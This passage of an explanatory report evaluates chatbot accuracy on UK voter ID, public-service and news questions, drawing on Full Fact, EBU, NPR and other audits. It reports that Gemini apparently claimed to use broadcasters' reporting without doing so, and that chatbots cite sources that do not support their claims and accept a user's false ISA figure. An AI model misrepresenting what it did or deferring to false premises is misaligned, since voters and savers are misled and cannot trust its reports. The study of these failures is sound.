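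A model can also give an out-of-date answer even when its training text includes the change. In the BBC's early 2025 study, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as first minister of Scotland, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Sunak had left office the previous July, but Sturgeon had resigned almost two years before the study came out. She had led Scotland for more than eight years, so the training text probably contained far more references to her as first minister than to any of her successors.

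A model also has no clock. The software around it can add today's date to its hidden instructions, but a developer using the API may have to supply it. Without the date, the model can only estimate it from its training text, and the estimate will tend to be too early because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards. Even with the date, it still has to work out that 21 months have passed and that figures of this kind usually change every spring.

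Hedging doesn't necessarily help when an answer is out of date. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes an answer that gave the threshold for declaring political donations as "typically £7,500 to parties and £1,500 to individual candidates". The figure for candidates was right, but the threshold for parties had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. "Typically" suggests that the amount varies from case to case, when the reader needed a warning that it might have changed.

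### What web search fixes, and what it doesn't

Web search can give a chatbot information from after its training cutoff, but only if the chatbot runs a search, finds a current page and reads it correctly. It may not search, because the model can't distinguish an outdated fact from a current one. If it already assigns a high probability to £45, it may answer without looking up the charge.

The second step depends on which pages the search engine puts first. Old pages have had longer to collect links from other sites, and search engines tend to rank pages with more links higher. DIGIT reports that Microsoft's Copilot cited out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence.

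Chatbots can also favour prominent pages over local ones. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) audited six chatbots on current news from six regions. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although only one of the six BBC regional services in the test publishes in English. English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited sites in every region. A similar preference within the UK would favour pages about England, which has most of the population and presumably most of the coverage, but the audit didn't test this.

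The third step can fail even when the page is reliable. Full Fact's *What photo ID do you need to vote in the UK?* was up to date on 6 May 2026, the day before elections in England, Scotland and Wales. It correctly said that the deadline to apply for a free voter ID certificate for those elections had passed. If a chatbot used that page in December and dropped the date, it could wrongly tell someone that they were too late to apply.

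Pages can also describe changes that haven't happened yet. In February 2026 the government introduced legislation to let voters use bank cards as ID. According to the House of Commons Library, polling stations still did not accept them in November and were unlikely to before the end of the year. The bill was still at committee stage in the House of Lords late that month, and UK Parliament's *Amendment 251 to Representation of the People Bill* refers to a section that would amend the voter ID requirement. A chatbot that mistook the bill for current law could lead someone to take only a bank card to a polling station.

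Full Fact's *Government not removing need to show ID to vote in some elections* (2026) examined social media posts that went further than the bill, claiming that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was changing the law so that people would need ID to use social media but not to vote. A chatbot searching for the latest news on voter ID in November might have found those posts, the fact check or both.

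Chatbots still made errors in recent American tests. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR story about a study of seven services. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The first study also counted incomplete answers, so the 13.9% figure doesn't show that chatbots had improved since September.

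The seven services included Google's AI Overviews, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity, which are all built around web search. Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, but if the rates are roughly right, much of the problem lies in how each service searches and reads, since all of them could access the same official pages.

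### Which elections require photo ID

The rule on voter ID, one of the topics in Full Fact's test, is simple but has exceptions. This table shows where people must show photo ID at a polling station, as of late November 2026. It combines the government's page *How to vote*, the House of Commons Library's list and Full Fact's explainer. A dash means that the nation has no such election.

| Election | England | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
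|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scottish Parliament, Senedd (Welsh Parliament) or Northern Ireland Assembly | – | No | No | Yes |
| Local council | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Police and crime commissioner | Yes | – | Yes | – |

England also requires photo ID for mayoral elections and local referendums. People in England, Scotland and Wales need it to sign a petition to recall an MP.

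The rules took effect at different times. Northern Ireland has required photo ID since 2003. Parliament passed the law for the rest of the UK in April 2022, and voters in Wales first had to show photo ID at polling stations in May 2024. The list of accepted documents also keeps changing. The government added the HM Armed Forces Veteran Card before the 2025 local elections, so a model trained only on earlier text would leave it out.

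On 7 May 2026, the right answer to "Do I need ID to vote today?" depended on where in the UK the voter lived. Voters in England's local elections had to show ID, but voters in the Scottish Parliament and Senedd elections did not.

The thinktank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika on one day in the run-up to the Scottish election. About a third of the responses contained factual errors, according to Local Government Lawyer, including the wrong election date and wrong information about whether voters had to bring ID. Scottish Parliament elections don't require ID, so the chatbots had presumably said that voters needed it, which is the error Full Fact describes.

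The official page may contribute to this error. It lists only the elections that require ID, so a Scottish voter has to notice that the Scottish Parliament is missing from the list. For Northern Ireland, the page says the rules are different but doesn't set them out in that section. A chatbot could find the right page, read the opening line about photo ID and still give a Scottish voter the wrong answer. The Commons Library's version is safer for this purpose because it also lists the elections that don't require ID.

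### Marking a one-sentence answer

Suppose a user asks, "Do I need ID to vote?", and a chatbot replies, "Yes, you need photo ID to vote in the UK."

The answer is right for nine of the table's 13 combinations of nation and election and wrong for four, all in Scotland or Wales. It is also wrong for anyone who votes by post, because the requirement applies only at polling stations. It therefore fails on factuality as a general statement about voting in the UK.

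The answer meets the test for timeliness, at least for now, but it would have been wrong for most of the UK before the 2022 law. It does badly on transparency because it gives no source and no indication that the rules vary.

England and Northern Ireland together have about seven-eighths of the UK's population. If users are spread in the same way, the answer is right for most people who ask and vote in person. The people it misleads all live in Scotland and Wales. An average over all users would therefore make the problem look small, even though a Scottish voter would get the wrong answer for two of the three kinds of election in the table.

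The two possible mistakes also do different harm. A Scottish voter with no photo ID who believes a chatbot's claim that it is required may stay at home, and nobody will record the lost vote. An English voter who is told that no ID is needed will learn otherwise at the polling station and can come back with ID later that day, if they have any. According to Electoral Commission figures that Full Fact cites, about 16,000 people who went to a polling station in the July 2024 general election could not vote because they didn't show accepted ID.

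### When a missing caveat becomes an error

No short answer can include every exception, so a tester needs a way to decide which omissions count. One reasonable test is whether the answer, read naturally, is false for someone it appears to cover. "You need photo ID to vote in the UK" appears to cover someone voting in a Scottish council election, but is false for them. "You need photo ID to vote in person at a UK general election" is true in all four nations. It doesn't cover council elections, so leaving them out doesn't make it false.

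How much an answer needs to cover also depends on what the user has told the chatbot. If a user writes "I live in Leeds and I'm voting in person on Thursday", England's rule is a complete answer, and a paragraph about the Senedd would be a distraction. If the user hasn't said where they live, the chatbot has to cover the main cases, say which one it is describing, or ask.

Some true caveats aren't worth including. For example, people who register to vote anonymously need a special document, but they are few, and most voters would gain nothing from reading about it. A caveat should be included when the number of people it affects, multiplied by the harm of leaving it out, outweighs the burden of making everyone else read it. By that standard, an exception covering council elections in two nations clearly belongs in a general answer.

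Other caveats matter only for particular questions. *How to vote* says an image of an ID on a phone isn't acceptable, while the House of Commons Library says voters can show the digital versions of the veterans' card and the e-visa. These rules are compatible if "image" means a photo of a physical document, but a chatbot that relied only on the first could wrongly tell a veteran that they can't use their phone as ID. People who ask about phones need this distinction, but it would distract most other people.

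A short correct answer might read:

> At a polling station, you need photo ID for UK general elections wherever you live, for local elections in England, and for all elections in Northern Ireland. You don't need it for council elections in Scotland or Wales, or to elect the Scottish Parliament or the Senedd. These were the rules in November 2026, and Parliament is considering changes.

This answer is under 60 words. It leaves out police and crime commissioner elections in Wales, which do require ID, so a voter in Cardiff might have to ask a second question, but nothing in it is false for that voter. A link to the official list would cover the remaining cases.

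A chatbot could do even better by first asking where the user lives and which election they mean, but a test that records only the first reply might count this as a failure to answer.

### What models know about gov.uk

The ODI's CitizenQuery-UK benchmark measures how well models answer questions about public services without searching the web. To build it, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*) copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and reference answers from each page. Every question came from an invented person with an age group, education level, income and home nation. The researchers used posts from Reddit and other forums as a guide to how people phrase such questions. After removing faulty entries, they had 22,066 question-and-answer pairs.

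They then tested 11 models, using 7,355 of the pairs for most and a sample of 500 for the four ChatGPT models. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reference answer and each response into separate claims. It then checked whether the reference answer supported each claim in the response. If the reference answer contains K facts, and the response makes N claims of which S have support, the score is:

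F = 2PR / (P + R), where P = S/N and R = min(S/K, 1)

P falls when a response includes unsupported claims, and R falls when it leaves facts out. If the reference answer has 10 facts and the response makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, P is 0.75, R is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82. The researchers also measured verbosity, which is N − K, and abstention, the share of questions that a model declined to answer.

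These are the results for five of the models when they answered without first seeing any example answers.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
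| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude but a lower mean and a much wider spread. Those figures would fit a model that scores about 0.96 on most questions and close to zero on roughly one in seven. The same calculation for Claude gives about one in 18. A person with a single question about a benefit might sensibly prefer Claude, despite its slightly lower median, because it gives fewer very bad answers.

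The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi declined most often, at 1.4%, but the tool for detecting refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so most of the other rates are hard to distinguish from zero. In its summary, the Open Data Institute argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" on such questions. Models probably give the advice anyway partly because scoring rules reward guessing.

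Asking for shorter answers didn't reliably help. When the researchers showed the models three example answers first, six of the 11 made fewer claims, and five of those six also scored lower. The drops were small, at most 0.05, but they suggest that models change more than the padding when they give a shorter answer.

The scores look generous. Even with perfect recall, Claude's mean score of 0.87 requires about 77% of its claims to be supported. Yet its responses contained on average 16.6 more claims than the reference answers had facts. To match both figures, a typical response would need more supported claims than the reference answer had facts, unless that answer had more than about 57 facts. The reference answers averaged only 499 characters. One fact can support several claims, and averages can hide unusual cases, but the small model that marked the responses may also have accepted claims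 that the reference answer didn't really support. The researchers compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgements and found only minor differences.

### What machine-written questions miss

CitizenQuery-UK's scoring could penalise the better response when the correct answer varies across the UK. For example, if the reference answer on voter ID covered only England, a response that correctly added the exception for Scottish council elections would score lower than one that ignored Scotland, because the reference answer wouldn't support the added claim.

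Majithia and colleagues treat gov.uk as the one authoritative source. This works well for income tax or passports, but less well where the devolved governments set the rules and publish them on their own sites. The reference answer to a question from an invented user in Scotland may therefore be based on a page about England. The benchmark can still catch some errors about where in the UK something applies. For example, the ODI's announcement describes a model that wrongly stated that a grant was available in Scotland.

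The reference answers go out of date too. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to update them regularly, but until they do, models will gain marks on the benchmark for repeating the old rule. A model that gave Eastmere's new £50 charge would lose marks if the reference answer dated from before April.

Three people checked the quality of the pairs by reviewing the same 100 twice. Even if they had found no mistakes, up to about 3% of the full set, or some 660 pairs, could still be faulty. When the law changes, Full Fact's staff could check and revise all 22 of their benchmark answers in an afternoon.

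The two projects had some contact. The paper thanks Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, for his insights, and he commented on the research at its launch, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Both projects found that chatbots give uneven answers, and their agreement is still useful because they used different questions, models and markers. But CitizenQuery-UK can't show how often a chatbot with web search gives outdated answers, because the researchers left web search for future work.

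### The Which? test

In September 2025 Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults about using AI to search the web. More than half did so, and around a third thought it was already more important to them than standard web searching. About half of users trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. One in six always or often relied on AI for financial advice, one in five for medical advice, and just over one in ten for legal advice.

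Which? also put 40 questions on subjects such as money, law and travel to six AI tools. Meta AI came last with 55%, according to TechRound, and ChatGPT, the most used tool in the survey, was second from last with 64%. Copilot scored 68%, Gemini 69% and Google's AI Overviews 70%. The companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so these scores from autumn 2025 are a poor guide to choosing a chatbot now. The kinds of mistake the tools made are more likely to still be relevant.

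People in the UK can put up to £20,000 a year into individual savings accounts (ISAs), which are free of tax, but Which? deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000 in one question. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules by paying in £5,000 too much. The false figure came from the user, so this isn't quite an outdated answer. But people often bring old figures to a chatbot, and one that accepts £25,000 without checking would probably accept last year's benefit rate too.

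Other answers were true for only some people. According to Which?, Copilot told travellers that they were always entitled to a full refund when an airline cancelled or delayed their flight, but this depends on the circumstances. ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. Which? pointed out that only people travelling on a visa need it, and that UK residents don't need a visa.

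That correction has the same fault as the answer it corrects. It is true of British citizens but not of every UK resident, because whether someone needs a Schengen visa for a short visit depends mainly on their nationality. An Indian citizen living in Birmingham would generally need both the visa and the insurance.

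## Sources, balance and the repetition of false claims

Full Fact found the chatbots inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims, though its summary doesn't include a rate or identify the worst chatbot. Links to sources count towards this transparency. For example, a traveller who doubts a chatbot's advice on Schengen insurance can check it in a minute if the answer links to an official page.

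The main result on civic responsibility was better, as none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The criterion also requires balance, but the summary of results doesn't cover it.

The word "core" means that the chatbots Full Fact tested got the central point right on these questions, but could still have made smaller mistakes around it. Suppose a rumour spreads in Eastmere that the council raised its garden waste charge to buy the mayor a car. A chatbot might correctly say that this is false, but add that the charge is £45, which was last year's price.

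### Four failures that look alike

An answer can use sources poorly or be unfair in several ways, some much harder to notice than others. These answers about Eastmere are invented.

| Failure | Example | What a reader must do to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No source | "The charge is £50." | Look for a link |
| Weak source | The same answer, with a link to a residents' forum | Judge the site |
| Source doesn't support the claim | "The £50 charge covers two bins", with a link to a council page that mentions one | Read the page |
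| True but unfairly framed | "The council has raised its charge by 11%", with no mention that every neighbouring council charges more | Already know what is missing |

The EBU and BBC study of news assistants found cases of each. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Gemini also cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and quoted a satirical radio sketch when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Weak sources can be more dangerous. When NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president, Copilot repeated a false claim from a site in a network of fake news outlets.

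Chatbots sometimes cite reputable sources that don't support their claims. Gemini cited a White House page when it stated that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* points out that the page described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl smuggling. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched without supporting it. These seem fairly common. Huo cites a paper by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated.

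The best example of unfair framing comes from the Belgian broadcaster VRT. ChatGPT told it that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. But scientists had recorded 219 events and investigated only 29 in detail, so the share of those examined was 86%. The word "analysed" made ChatGPT's sentence false. If ChatGPT had written "recorded", every figure would have been right, but most readers would still have been misled.

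### What the broadcasters' journalists found

The EBU study is the largest of these audits to rely on human markers. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put their 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, and lifted the technical blocks that normally stop AI companies from accessing it. Then 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

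The journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context.

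The study's figures for each assistant depend heavily on the sourcing criterion. The facts column excludes errors in direct quotations, which the journalists marked separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

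Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Leaving it out would cut the headline figure from 45% to 34%. If quotation errors are also counted, Gemini is no longer the most accurate, and all four assistants have error rates between 18% and 22%.

The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, typically crediting the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to follow the instruction to use that broadcaster's reporting without actually doing so. Few ordinary users add such an instruction, so they may see fewer false credits. But a request for sources does not easily explain why 42% of answers had no direct link.

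Nobody appears to have repeated the full study by early December 2026, although EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The nearest evidence of a trend comes from the BBC, which had run an earlier round alone. Significant issues affected 51% of the 362 answers in that round and 37% of the 237 in its second, a fall that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the broadcasters had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to easier questions.

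The figures are also old: ChatGPT's free version still ran on GPT-4o at the time.

### Why balance is harder to mark than fact

An annotator can check Eastmere's charge against one page. But to decide whether an answer about scrapping the charge is balanced, she has to judge which arguments belong in it and how much space each deserves, and there is no published answer to check her judgment against.

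The companies describe fairness in different ways. Anthropic's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. OpenAI pointed NPR to its model guidelines, which favour emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can require different answers. If a user asks whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, equal depth for both sides would mislead. If the user asks whether voters should have to show ID, evidence can help estimate how much fraud the rule prevents and how many people it turns away, but it can't settle how to weigh the two against each other.

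A good answer on voter ID therefore has to follow the evidence on factual questions and be even-handed about values. An annotator who expects equal space for both sides throughout would penalise such an answer for dismissing a weak factual claim, while one who only checks facts would miss the imbalance in an answer that gives three accurate arguments for voter ID and none against.

Testers can check part of this without deciding what the ideal answer is. They could ask a chatbot for the best case for scrapping Eastmere's charge, then for the best case for keeping it, and compare the length of the answers and the number of caveats in each. If it argues one side fluently and lectures the user about the other, the reason might be bias or that one case really is weaker, and someone still has to judge which.

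Full Fact's own staff decide what counts as a correct answer, though the charity publishes its benchmark answers so critics can dispute particular wording. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* used separate groups of experts for the reference answers and the marking, which makes it harder for one person's view to determine both. The EBU's markers judged how assistants had treated journalism by the markers' own employers, while the EBU was pressing regulators to act against AI companies. They didn't know which assistant they were marking, which guards against favouring one company but not against a general dislike of all of them.

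The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each set contained only about 120 answers, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 18 points between the highest and lowest of 23 such sets, not 41. Some journalists may have been stricter than others, or some assistants may have been worse in Georgian than in English. The study can't separate these explanations because each group marked different answers.

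It also doesn't clearly confirm that balance is harder to mark. Significant problems with context ranged from 4% to 24%, a narrower range than the 8% to 40% for accuracy. To measure disagreement properly, the EBU would have needed several broadcasters to mark the same answers.

### Forum AI's machine judge

Forum AI used its own AI model to grade chatbot answers, which avoided differences between human markers. In May 2026, the company released results for 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, covering politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and consumer questions. Grok made at least one factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, compared with almost 36% for the four chatbots together.

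The political results are harder to interpret because they depend on where the judge, Forum AI's model, places the centre. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. If the model places the centre too far to the right, balanced answers will look left-wing. That error would shift all four chatbots' results in the same direction, so it couldn't explain why Grok came out on the opposite side from the others, but it could easily change which chatbot looked closest to neutral.

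Forum AI built the judge with input from experts on foreign affairs and geopolitics, so its standard of balance has a human origin. Any blind spot those experts share will also affect thousands of marks in the same way. A panel of 271 journalists is less consistent, but their individual biases partly cancel out.

The chatbots also cited state-controlled media such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT in 35% of their answers to foreign policy questions. The rate was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. The EBU acknowledges that the Kremlin's website may be an appropriate source for the Russian government's official view. Citing it becomes a problem when a chatbot presents that view as established fact. Gemini came close to doing this when the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president. It cited only two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy, and it left out the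 constitutional changes that had let him stay in office.

Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, and it considers this one of its sharpest findings. Part of the reason may be that longer answers with more citations make more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to give answers credit just for including links.

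None of these scores shows how far a chatbot should go in helping someone decide how to vote. Bot Mutiny reports that NPR pushed five chatbots for lists of candidates to vote for before the US midterms, and that four supplied some. Matching candidates' records to a voter's stated priorities might count as support for informed participation, but it is much harder to defend a chatbot that names candidates without asking about the voter's priorities, even if everything it says about them is right.

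### Fifteen false stories

A test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026 gives some support to Full Fact's good result on misinformation. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web search available.

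On average, the six chatbots debunked the false stories in the test about three-quarters of the time. One story blamed Ukraine for shelling a historic monastery that Russia had hit. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete fail, and anything in between was "muddled". NPR judged the gist and central facts of each answer but did not check every sentence.

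When the researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. A pro-Russian video had impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. That caveat is better than nothing, but many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

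To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This was generous to the search engines, since one good link was enough for a page to pass, even if it came last and few people would click on it. Even so, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the falsehood most of the time. After NPR shared those failures, Bing stopped showing summaries for the same queries, which removes the errors but doesn't show that the system has improved.

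Google said its products had done well but disagreed with the method. It argued that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. The point about rarity is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users see propaganda, but it matters less for someone who has just seen the monastery story and wants to know whether it is true.

The 180 chatbot answers also came from only 15 stories, which is a small sample. If the chatbots tended to succeed or fail together on a story, the true rate for similar stories could plausibly be anywhere from half to nine-tenths.

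Older figures suggest how much refusals affect such tests. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the other answers were correct, accurate responses also rose, from 51% to 65%. The tools had become both more useful and more harmful because they had started answering questions they used to avoid.

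The sources available online about a subject also make a large difference. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who spoke to NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This fits the contrast between Full Fact's benchmark and its earlier trial, whose 39 logged errors mostly concerned images and videos that fact checkers had not yet covered. NPR noticed a similar pattern in Claude, which cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story.

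### Why the failure rates are so far apart

Forum AI reported that 90% of election answers failed, the EBU found significant issues in 45% of news answers, and the chatbots in NPR's test fell short on about 25% of answers. Most of the difference between these rates could exist even if the chatbots were equally good in all three tests.

The bar for an "issue" has the biggest effect. The EBU's own data can produce very different headlines:

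| What counts as a failure | Share of the EBU's answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, however minor | 81% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, however minor | 48% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| A significant factual inaccuracy, leaving out quotations | 17% |

The closest match for Forum AI's 36% is probably the EBU's 48%. By that measure, the assistants the EBU tested in mid-2025 did worse than the chatbots in Forum AI's test, even though the EBU's headline figure of 45% is half of Forum AI's 90%. Comparing the two headline figures would therefore be misleading. The questions and markers differed too much for the closer comparison to prove progress.

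Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. If each factual claim independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one error. NPR's focus on the gist largely removes this effect, but the effect may be important for voter guides, which need to cover many candidates and policies. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. The October study of voting logistics, where a typical question concerns one deadline or rule, found 13.9% of answers outdated or inaccurate.

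The rate of problems also varies by subject within a single audit. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll changes as rescuers find more bodies, and early estimates stay online, whereas the number of hosts was settled years ago. The EBU chose its questions from things people search for and did not try to trick the assistants. Half of NPR's questions contained a false premise, which made them harder to answer correctly, but every one concerned a story that NewsGuard had already investigated.

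Full Fact's questions are probably relatively easy on misinformation but more demanding on caveats, so a mixed result is roughly what these audits suggest.

### What happens when a model gets the right evidence

If poor sources cause much of the trouble, supplying good ones should help. The Stanford-led study of claims from the US fact-checking site PolitiFact tested this. The researchers, led by Matthew DeVerna, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims and asked them to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had assigned.

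They then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, their software found the most relevant summaries and added them to the question. The models' scores more than tripled on average. The best combination reached a macro F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. Scores with step-by-step reasoning or ordinary web search had been far lower.

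PolitiFact began in 2007 and the claims span 18 years, so the researchers probably tested models from around 2025. Newer models with better search may need less help.

The size of the jump is also partly due to the task. A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact said "Pants on Fire" scores nothing for that claim, although both verdicts reject it. PolitiFact had already checked every claim in the test, so the database presumably contained its verdict on most of them. A model given the right summary mainly had to copy the verdict. The results are therefore much better evidence that a model can use an existing fact check than that it can weigh evidence for itself. Finding existing fact checks is still valuable, because many false claims recur, and a chatbot that did it reliably would help a lot of people.

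Reliable sources can still add up to an unbalanced selection, so a test that scores only source quality can miss a political lean. When the models searched the web, nearly 99% of the sources they cited were rated generally credible by NewsGuard, yet the mix leaned to the left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact from the count. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, their search tools or the range of material online caused the lean.

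Curated fact checks can do little in the hours after a new claim appears, when nobody has written one yet.

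## Trust: whether readers can tell good answers from bad

A chatbot's confident tone does harm when readers treat it as a sign that the answer is true. Suppose a chatbot tells an Eastmere resident, without hedging, that garden waste collection costs £45. The tone does no harm if she doubts the answer and finds the real charge of £50 on the council's website.

### What warranted trust means

The researchers Lee and See define trust as expecting someone or something to help you reach a goal when you can't be sure that it will. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a paper on how people check chatbots, uses their definition. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice.

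Trust in a source is warranted when it matches the source's reliability on each kind of question, not just on average. For example, a chatbot might be right about collection days 95% of the time and about charges, which change every April, 60% of the time. If a resident asks both kinds of question equally often and assumes the chatbot is right 78% of the time on everything, her trust is about right on average, but she trusts it too little about collection days and too much about charges.

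Trusting a source doesn't rule out checking it. The same resident could reasonably accept the collection day and look up the charge before paying.

### Judging an answer by its text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the model's internal probability for each answer, which participants never saw.

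The researchers scored these estimates by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer had the higher estimate. Random guessing scores 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a reader has time to check a fifth of all the answers. Checking at random would catch 20% of the errors. Checking the answers she finds least convincing would catch about 29%, if her ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. She would catch about 54% if she used the model's internal probabilities to choose which answers to check.

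Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may exaggerate this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected 80% might have been right about chatbots in everyday use and still looked overconfident here. The comparison of right and wrong answers is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on how many answers were right overall.

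In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone and length of the explanations. Participants gave lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" and higher ones to those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their ratings but did not help them tell good answers from bad. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

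Developers may be unintentionally making this worse. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to write explanations that are too convincing.

Tone can help readers if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at judging the answers. But the researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so no participant used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout.

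Recognising a doubtful answer also didn't help participants find the right one. On the exam questions, they saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge is much more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

### Confidence labels

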